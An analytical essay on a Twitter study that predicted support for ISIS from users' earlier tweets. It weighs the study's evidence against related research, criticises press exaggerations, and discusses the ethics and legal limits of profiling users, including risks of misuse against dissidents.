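The high figures for Syria, Yemen and Libya fit the Arab Spring explanation, since all three had uprisings that ended badly, but they could also be due to war. All three were at war, as was Iraq, and Magdy, Darwish and Weber point out that four of the top five countries were in military conflict. Egypt is a better test because its revolution had clearly failed and it was not in a civil war. It also supplied more of the supporters' listed hashtags than any other country. Yet its figure of 4 is slightly below the average of about 5 for all the users the researchers could locate. They located too few supporters for this to refute the explanation, and they call the analysis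 a proof of concept.

The researchers did not match the groups by date either, and many opponents had opened their accounts in mid-2014, a spike they could not explain. Those accounts have no tweets from the 2011 protests or the 2013 coup. If more opponents than supporters had short histories, hashtags from the uprisings would be associated with ISIS support just because supporters were more likely to have been on Twitter at the time.

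Before the declaration, using the Nusra Front's hashtag was a sign that someone would later support ISIS, and afterwards it was a sign of opposition. The two groups had started as allies but were fighting each other by early 2014, so what the hashtag indicated about a person could depend on when they used it.

Magdy and colleagues also looked at how the news affected the tweets about ISIS they collected in late 2014. The daily numbers of supportive and hostile tweets were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Hostile tweets generally peaked on news of murdered hostages, torture or the enslavement of Yazidi women. Supportive tweets peaked when ISIS released videos or won major battles. The supportive share of the total grew over the period, though the researchers could not tell whether that growth was organic.

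These peaks suggest that people were also drawn to ISIS because it seemed to be winning. Magdy, Darwish and Weber cite research that credits ISIS's recruitment mostly to its military victories, above all the capture of Mosul. But the daily counts don't distinguish new supporters from existing ones who posted more on a good day for ISIS, and the researchers write in the preprint that "it is very hard to determine causality". They also report that ISIS supporters attached their messages to popular hashtags, including one for a soccer match and one for the Jordanian pilot whom ISIS had captured, so using a hashtag did not always mean caring about its subject.

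### Evidence from other studies

Some research on the wider Arab internet makes a link between the uprisings and later extremism more plausible. The Pacific Standard magazine article *From ‘Facebook Revolution’ to ‘Twitter Jihad’* describes a 2014 study in which James Danowski and Han Woo Park found that radical Islamist ideas had become more common on websites in the countries where the early uprisings took place. That fits the Arab Spring explanation, but the study compares countries, so it can't show that the protesters themselves became more radical.

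The same article describes work by Marc Lynch, Deen Freelon and Sean Aday, who analyzed five million tweets about Syria from 2011 to 2013. At first people linked Syria's protests closely with those in other Arab countries, but in less than a year this gave way to sectarian and Islamist ways of talking about the war. Someone tweeting about Syrian rebels in 2013 may therefore have seen little connection to the Arab Spring, even though Magdy and colleagues count hashtags about the rebels as support for it. The historian Joel Beinin went further and told Pacific Standard that events in Syria had "absolutely nothing whatsoever to do" with those in Tunisia, because foreign powers had armed Syria's factions. He was explaining the causes of the war, not what ISIS supporters felt, but his point shows that the phrase "failed Arab Spring" groups together quite different events.

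The closest comparable Twitter study is Rowe and Saif's *Mining Pro-ISIS Radicalisation Signals from Social Media Users* (2021), first presented in 2016. Rowe and Saif examined 154,000 users in Europe and looked for when each began to share material from pro-ISIS accounts or use pro-ISIS language. Only 727 did so, about one in 210, and the vast majority started in the summer of 2014, when ISIS was publishing videos of beheadings. Because the study compares each user's behaviour with their own earlier behaviour, differences between countries matter less than in the Qatar study.

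Lancaster University, where Rowe worked, reported in 2016 that before these signals appeared, users often wrote about politics and frequently used words such as "Syria", "Israel" and "Egypt" in a negative way. Afterwards they used religious words such as "Allah" and "Quran" more often. This supports the broader idea that political anger can come before religious language. It is weaker evidence for the role of the Arab Spring, because anger about Israel has other sources and the researchers had specifically collected tweets related to Syria.

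Rowe and Saif also found that social ties mattered a great deal. Users tended to pick up pro-ISIS terms from people with whom they shared many connections, and Lancaster University reported that users had often begun talking to new people shortly before doing so. The Qatar team's classifier included the names of the accounts that users mentioned, but the preprint's explanation leaves these out. Of two people with the same view of Egypt's coup, one might have come to support ISIS and the other to oppose it because they talked to different people.

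Religion looks more important in *A Semantic Graph-Based Approach for Radicalisation Detection on Social Media* (2017), by Saif, Dickinson and colleagues. They took the 566 of those 727 users whose accounts were still accessible, added 566 opponents of ISIS, and compared the names and concepts in their English tweets. The supporters' most distinctive terms were mostly religious, while the opponents wrote more about places and politics. Supporters used the word "Allah" an average of 42.6 times each, compared with 1.3 times for opponents.

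This is nearly the opposite of the Qatar result, but the two don't necessarily conflict. Saif and colleagues used whole timelines, including tweets from after people had taken ISIS's side, which is when Rowe and Saif saw religious language increase. Their users also lived in Europe, and they counted ordinary words as well as hashtags. The comparison shows how much the apparent motive depends on which tweets and words researchers examine. Running the same count of religious words on tweets from the Qatar team's before period would fairly test their claim that politics mattered more.

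Mitts (2018), in *From Isolation to Radicalization*, tested a different grievance, hostility towards Muslims in Western Europe. She collected about 15,000 accounts that activist hackers had flagged as belonging to ISIS, along with their 1.6 million followers. She used the locations of users' online friends to estimate where each user lived, which gave her 175,015 users in France, Britain, Germany and Belgium. She then compared their behaviour with the local vote for far-right parties, her measure of anti-Muslim feeling.

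Each extra percentage point of far-right vote was associated with a 6 percent rise in the chance that a user was a flagged ISIS activist. Since only about 5 users in 1,000 were flagged, that is roughly 0.3 more per 1,000. Mitts says this correlation is not evidence of cause, and hostility might follow from local support for ISIS as well as encourage it. To get better evidence of cause, she looked at the days around terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, an ISIS video and a wave of anti-Muslim marches. After the attacks and the video, pro-ISIS posting increased more where the far right was strong, although not on every measure she tried. After the marches, the difference was significant only when she also counted criticism of the West.

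Her results support the general idea that feeling rejected can draw people towards ISIS, but they don't test the Arab Spring explanation. All the users she studied already followed ISIS accounts or belonged to the group's network, and she set aside the question of what first attracts someone to extremism. She also notes that recruits' motives seem to have been different in the Middle East and North Africa, though she thinks people shut out by authoritarian governments might react similarly.

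Unlike the Qatar study, Mitts had a measure of the grievance that did not come from the users' own tweets. A similar study of the Arab Spring could compare support for ISIS in towns where governments had crushed protests with support in similar towns where they had not. Magdy and colleagues could not have made this comparison with their data, because they did not know the home country of more than 95 percent of the ISIS supporters they studied.

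## How was the study reported, and what are the ethical objections to profiling users this way?

MIT Technology Review covered the preprint in March 2015, the month it came out. Its writer called the research a step towards understanding why people like Ahmed Al-Darawy, the Egyptian ex-policeman, end up dying on the battlefield, but ended by warning that classifying people as potential ISIS supporters "raises the dangerous prospect of a kind of thought police". Murrell (2015) quotes this warning in *Tweets Reveal Patterns of Support or Opposition for ISIL*, but three later articles left it out.

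### From supporters to fighters

The boldest headline was Science Times' *Scientists Use Twitter to Predict Who Will Fight for ISIS*. Magdy, Darwish and Weber had studied people who expressed support for ISIS on Twitter, but they had no information on whether any of these people fought for it. The article describes the method as predicting support or opposition, but it also suggests that the researchers had profiled people likely to join ISIS. It claims that as many as 200,000 foreign fighters had joined the group since the previous summer. *Online extremism and the communities that sustain it* (Benigni, Joseph and Carley, 2017) reports that American intelligence put the group's entire fighting force in Iraq and Syria at between 9,000 and 18,000 in January 2015.

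The preprint contributed to the confusion. Magdy and colleagues open with Al-Darawy, who did fight, and with a German journalist's account of an ISIS fighter who had just finished a law degree and turned down good job offers. They note in passing that supporting ISIS does not necessarily mean joining it, but they wait until the limitations section near the end to explain that they are not studying fighters, and a journalist in a hurry could easily miss that explanation.

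The Citizen, an Indian news site, used a more accurate headline, *Using Twitter To Understand The Origins Of Support For The Islamic State*. It compared the study's subjects with the man behind a prominent pro-ISIS Twitter account, who turned out to be a Bangalore executive whose Facebook page was full of pizza dinners. The Citizen seems to have adapted the MIT Technology Review article, since its odd phrase "the researchers co trained" looks like a hasty edit of "Magdy and co trained". Science Times openly credits MIT Technology Review. Both adaptations end with the 87 percent figure, which appeared two paragraphs before the warning in the MIT article.

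Both also wrongly said that the 165,000 accounts dated from before ISIS appeared. In the preprint, these are the accounts that the researchers could still download in November 2014, and many were only weeks old. The mistake makes the study look much stronger as a forecast, as if the researchers had followed 165,000 people from before ISIS existed.

Woollacott's (2015) New Statesman article that September, *The algorithm that can predict Isis's next move*, presented the classifier as a way to use Twitter against ISIS. The algorithm in the headline, however, came from Paulo Shakarian of Arizona State University, who had looked for patterns in 2,200 recorded incidents of ISIS activity and found, for example, that car bombs in Baghdad came before infantry attacks in northern cities. Woollacott added that "the military is already taking notice of these tools". Her evidence was that the US Department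 of Defense was talking to Shakarian and had awarded $8 million in grants for social science projects, one of which aimed to predict and influence insurgents' behaviour using Twitter. None of this involved the Qatar study, which predicted people's opinions rather than insurgents' actions.

### What the authors wrote about purpose and risk

Magdy and colleagues did not propose any military use. They wrote that studying sympathizers was crucial to finding solutions that "go beyond the identification and elimination of individuals". The phrase could mean replacing such measures or adding to them, and they didn't say what the solutions might be. In their one-page 2016 abstract, they presented the work as a way to study "the root causes of political polarization".

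Magdy, Darwish and Weber suggested applying a future classifier to people who might never state a view on ISIS, which is harder to reconcile with this aim. They wanted a more representative sample, a reasonable goal that requires only totals, but to get the totals this way, a program has to assign a stance to each silent person. They did not discuss what might happen to someone labelled a supporter, though they evidently knew the label could be dangerous, because they suggested that supporters hid their locations for fear of prosecution.

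The preprint has no ethics section and does not mention a review by an ethics board. The research ethicist Buchanan (2017), in *Considering the ethics of big data research*, describes such omissions as common in research on large datasets, and on Twitter in particular.

As their one precaution, Magdy, Darwish and Weber printed their sample tweets in English translation and labelled them T1 to T10 instead of giving usernames. This protects the users from a casual reader, but each tweet also has its date and many have their hashtags, so someone with good Arabic could probably have found some of the originals through Twitter's search page. One of these users had posted about the crimes of Egypt's "military coup", and another seems to have been posting from the front line against ISIS, so both might have had good reasons to avoid attention. Paraphrasing the tweets and giving only the year would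 have made the same points at less risk.

Magdy was more explicit about privacy in later work. He and his colleagues put "Predicting Unspoken Views" in the title of their 2016 study of American attitudes after the Paris attacks. In a journal version, Darwish, Magdy and colleagues (2018) reported that people's earlier interactions on Twitter predicted their attitude to Muslims with an F-score of 82 percent, even when they had never mentioned the subject. The next year, Aldayel and Magdy wrote in their abstract that their findings had "distinct privacy implications".

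### Public posts and consent

The preprint describes no attempt to ask users for permission. The usual defence is that the tweets were public. Conway (2021), in *Online Extremism and Terrorism Research Ethics*, explains that researchers who take this view compare an open Twitter account to a letter in a newspaper, whose writer knows that strangers will read it and can use a pseudonym. A Twitter user, they add, can also make the account private. Benigni and colleagues reply that hiding one's account or leaving the platform is often unrealistic. They also think that people who know companies use their posts for marketing may still object to intelligence agencies using them.

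The comparison with a newspaper letter works quite well for the declarations in the Qatar study, since someone who praises ISIS on an open account presumably wants people to read it. It works less well for tweets from the before period. The user who posted in February 2011 that Benghazi was cleaning its streets could not have known that researchers would use the tweet to study support for ISIS. Conway concludes that the only extremist material that is undoubtedly public is what groups produce to be copied and spread, such as official propaganda. Very little of the Qatar team's training data for the classifier fits that description.

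This defence is also weaker because Magdy, Darwish and Weber chose Twitter expecting people to reveal things there that they would not tell an interviewer. A person who refuses to answer a survey question about ISIS has declined to take part in the research, and inferring the answer from that person's old tweets gets around the refusal. Access to views that people would withhold from an interviewer makes the data more useful, but it also makes the lack of consent more serious.

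Still, asking every user for consent would have been a bad idea. The team downloaded the timelines of 165,000 users, most of whom it could not have reached except through Twitter. Conway argues that contacting pseudonymous users to ask for consent can itself invade their privacy and harm them. That seems especially true here, because an invitation to join a study of ISIS supporters could endanger someone if the police looked at their phone. Requiring consent would also bias the sample towards people with nothing to fear.

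Conway thinks researchers who can't ask for consent still have a duty to avoid harming the people they study, and some would say a greater one. She adds that naming individual users is "almost never necessary", since press coverage can exaggerate the findings and a person identified as an extremist may lose their job. She was writing about research on online extremism in general, not judging the Qatar study. By her standard, Magdy, Darwish and Weber were right to leave out usernames, but they should also have considered who else might use their method.

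### Wrong labels and unwelcome right ones

A classifier can harm people by labelling them wrongly. If 1 percent of a population supported ISIS, the Qatar classifier's error rates imply that most of the people it flagged would not be supporters. A wrong label does little damage in the preprint, where it only slightly shifts a comparison between thousands of users, but it could lead to an interrogation if it put someone on a police list.

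Benigni and colleagues discuss this problem in their own study. They started with five known ISIS propagandists and collected the accounts they followed, then the accounts those accounts followed, for a total of 119,156 profiles. Their classifier labelled about 22,000 of them as part of the community that supported ISIS or spread its propaganda. It was 96 percent accurate on their training data, so they expected more than 900 of the 22,000 labels to be wrong. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the error rate among flagged accounts can differ from the overall rate of 4 percent. They advise anyone planning to act on such labels to combine them with other intelligence.

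An accurate label can also do harm. People whose government jails its critics may keep quiet about politics for safety, and a program that works out their views removes that protection. The best reply is that researchers need to know what silent people think, because otherwise they will mistake the views of the most vocal users for public opinion. That is a good reason to estimate what share of a population holds a view, but not to keep a list of who holds it. A research team could delete the individual labels once it had the total.

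### Why reuse by governments matters here

The classifier treated opposition to Arab governments as a sign of future ISIS support, but much of that opposition was peaceful, such as the Saudi sit-in and the Kuwaiti protest march. A government that ran the classifier on its own citizens would get a list largely of its critics, and could cite the published accuracy of 87 percent to call them likely terrorists.

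This worry is realistic in Egypt. The label "terrorist" came to cover reformist Muslim Brotherhood members and leftist student activists as well as radical jihadists, according to *Revolution and Counterrevolution in Egypt* (2024). The Arabist's *In Translation* recounts that in January 2016, around the fifth anniversary of the uprising, the Egyptian authorities reportedly searched hundreds of apartments in central Cairo and made young people show their social media accounts. First Monday published the Qatar study the following month. The police were already treating people's online history as grounds for suspicion, though nothing in these sources suggests that they used a classifier.

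Benigni and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method to find "political opposition or dissidents". They had seen signs of this when the versions of their classifier that ignored hashtags "routinely identified online activism related to a variety of causes". The Qatar study's method would be at least as easy to misuse, since its classifier relied on what people wrote about politics.

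Buchanan was commenting on the work of Benigni and colleagues, which she had reviewed for the journal PLOS ONE, not on the Qatar study. She asks what would change if the researchers had been looking for sympathizers of Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence, instead of ISIS. Her point is that the method could be used almost unchanged to find whatever group its user chooses, so the wickedness of ISIS can't justify the method in general. She also worries about "downstream harms", which are hard to predict when a study begins.

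Even so, Buchanan wanted the paper published. She found its methods valid and its subject important, and thought researchers should also consider what would be lost by not doing such work. She credited Benigni and colleagues with discussing the ethical problems and pointing out that their data could serve several purposes. The preprint of the Qatar study has no such discussion, but her other reasons would apply to that study too, at least for someone who accepts its methods.

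Another argument for publication is that the Qatar team used a standard classifier and existing software, so withholding the paper would hardly have stopped a government with competent programmers. Publishing it at least let Twitter users know what their old tweets could reveal. I find this persuasive about the software, but a government could misuse the study without it.

A government could cite the study's conclusion that frustrated revolutionaries turn to ISIS as a reason to watch anyone who had protested, even though the evidence for that conclusion is weak.

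### Research built to find individuals

Unlike the Qatar team, Klausen, Marks and Zaman, in *Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks* (2016), wanted to give the authorities tools for finding extremist accounts, if possible before the accounts had posted anything, and for finding the same users again after Twitter suspended them. In *Fighting the terrorist threat online* (2018), INFORMS's press release for the published version, Marks, a US Army officer, said that "we can automatically figure out who is an extremist" and keep that person off the network.

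Klausen and colleagues began with about 5,000 accounts that belonged to known ISIS members or had many connections to them, and added the accounts' friends and followers. Their model predicted which accounts Twitter would suspend, using details such as the age of the account, whether it shared its location, and which of 2,376 ISIS-linked accounts it followed, but not the content of tweets. They treated every suspended account as extremist, although they did not know why Twitter had suspended it.

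The model found about 60 percent of the suspended accounts while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the others. Since 5.4 percent of all the accounts had been suspended, it would flag about 32 suspended accounts and 95 others in every 1,000, so roughly three of every four flagged accounts had not been suspended. Klausen and colleagues point out that some of these did support ISIS and had not yet been suspended. But many belonged to researchers or the media, or were hard to interpret. One of five they picked at random was a pornography account that followed none of the ISIS-linked accounts they had started from. They printed the screen names of all five, which Conway advises against.

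The press release does not mention this false-alarm rate. The 2 percent error rate it gives is for the separate task of matching several accounts to one user.

Klausen and colleagues could find no clear pattern in which accounts raised or lowered the predicted risk, and didn't need one for their purpose. Magdy, Darwish and Weber used their classifier mainly to explain support for ISIS, but it also gave every user a score, which someone else could use to pick out individuals. Counting how many people in each group had used each hashtag would have served their purpose better and been much less useful to the police.

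### Rules and government screening since 2025

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs. Conway notes that it allows the use of such data if the person has "manifestly made public" the information. A tweet praising ISIS on an open account may well meet that condition. A prediction based on tweets about Egypt is harder to justify on this ground, because the person published the tweets but not the conclusion. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the special protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. The regulation has a separate exception for scientific research with safeguards, so it does not rule out studies of this kind.

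Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Private support for ISIS is an opinion, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a program that predicts only that. The ban also leaves room for systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, the purpose for which a government would be most likely to want a list of ISIS sympathizers.

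In April 2025, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services announced that it would check immigrants' social media for support of antisemitic terrorist organizations, including Hamas, and for other antisemitic activity. Officers would count such posts against people applying for permanent residence, among others. The policy looks at what applicants have already posted and doesn't depend on a forecast like the Qatar team's, but officers still have to decide what counts as support, and they can hold a post against someone who has committed no crime. In the Qatar study, #I_am_with_Hamas was one of the hashtags that predicted opposition to ISIS, so a user the classifier would have marked as anti-ISIS could look to an immigration officer like a supporter of Hamas.
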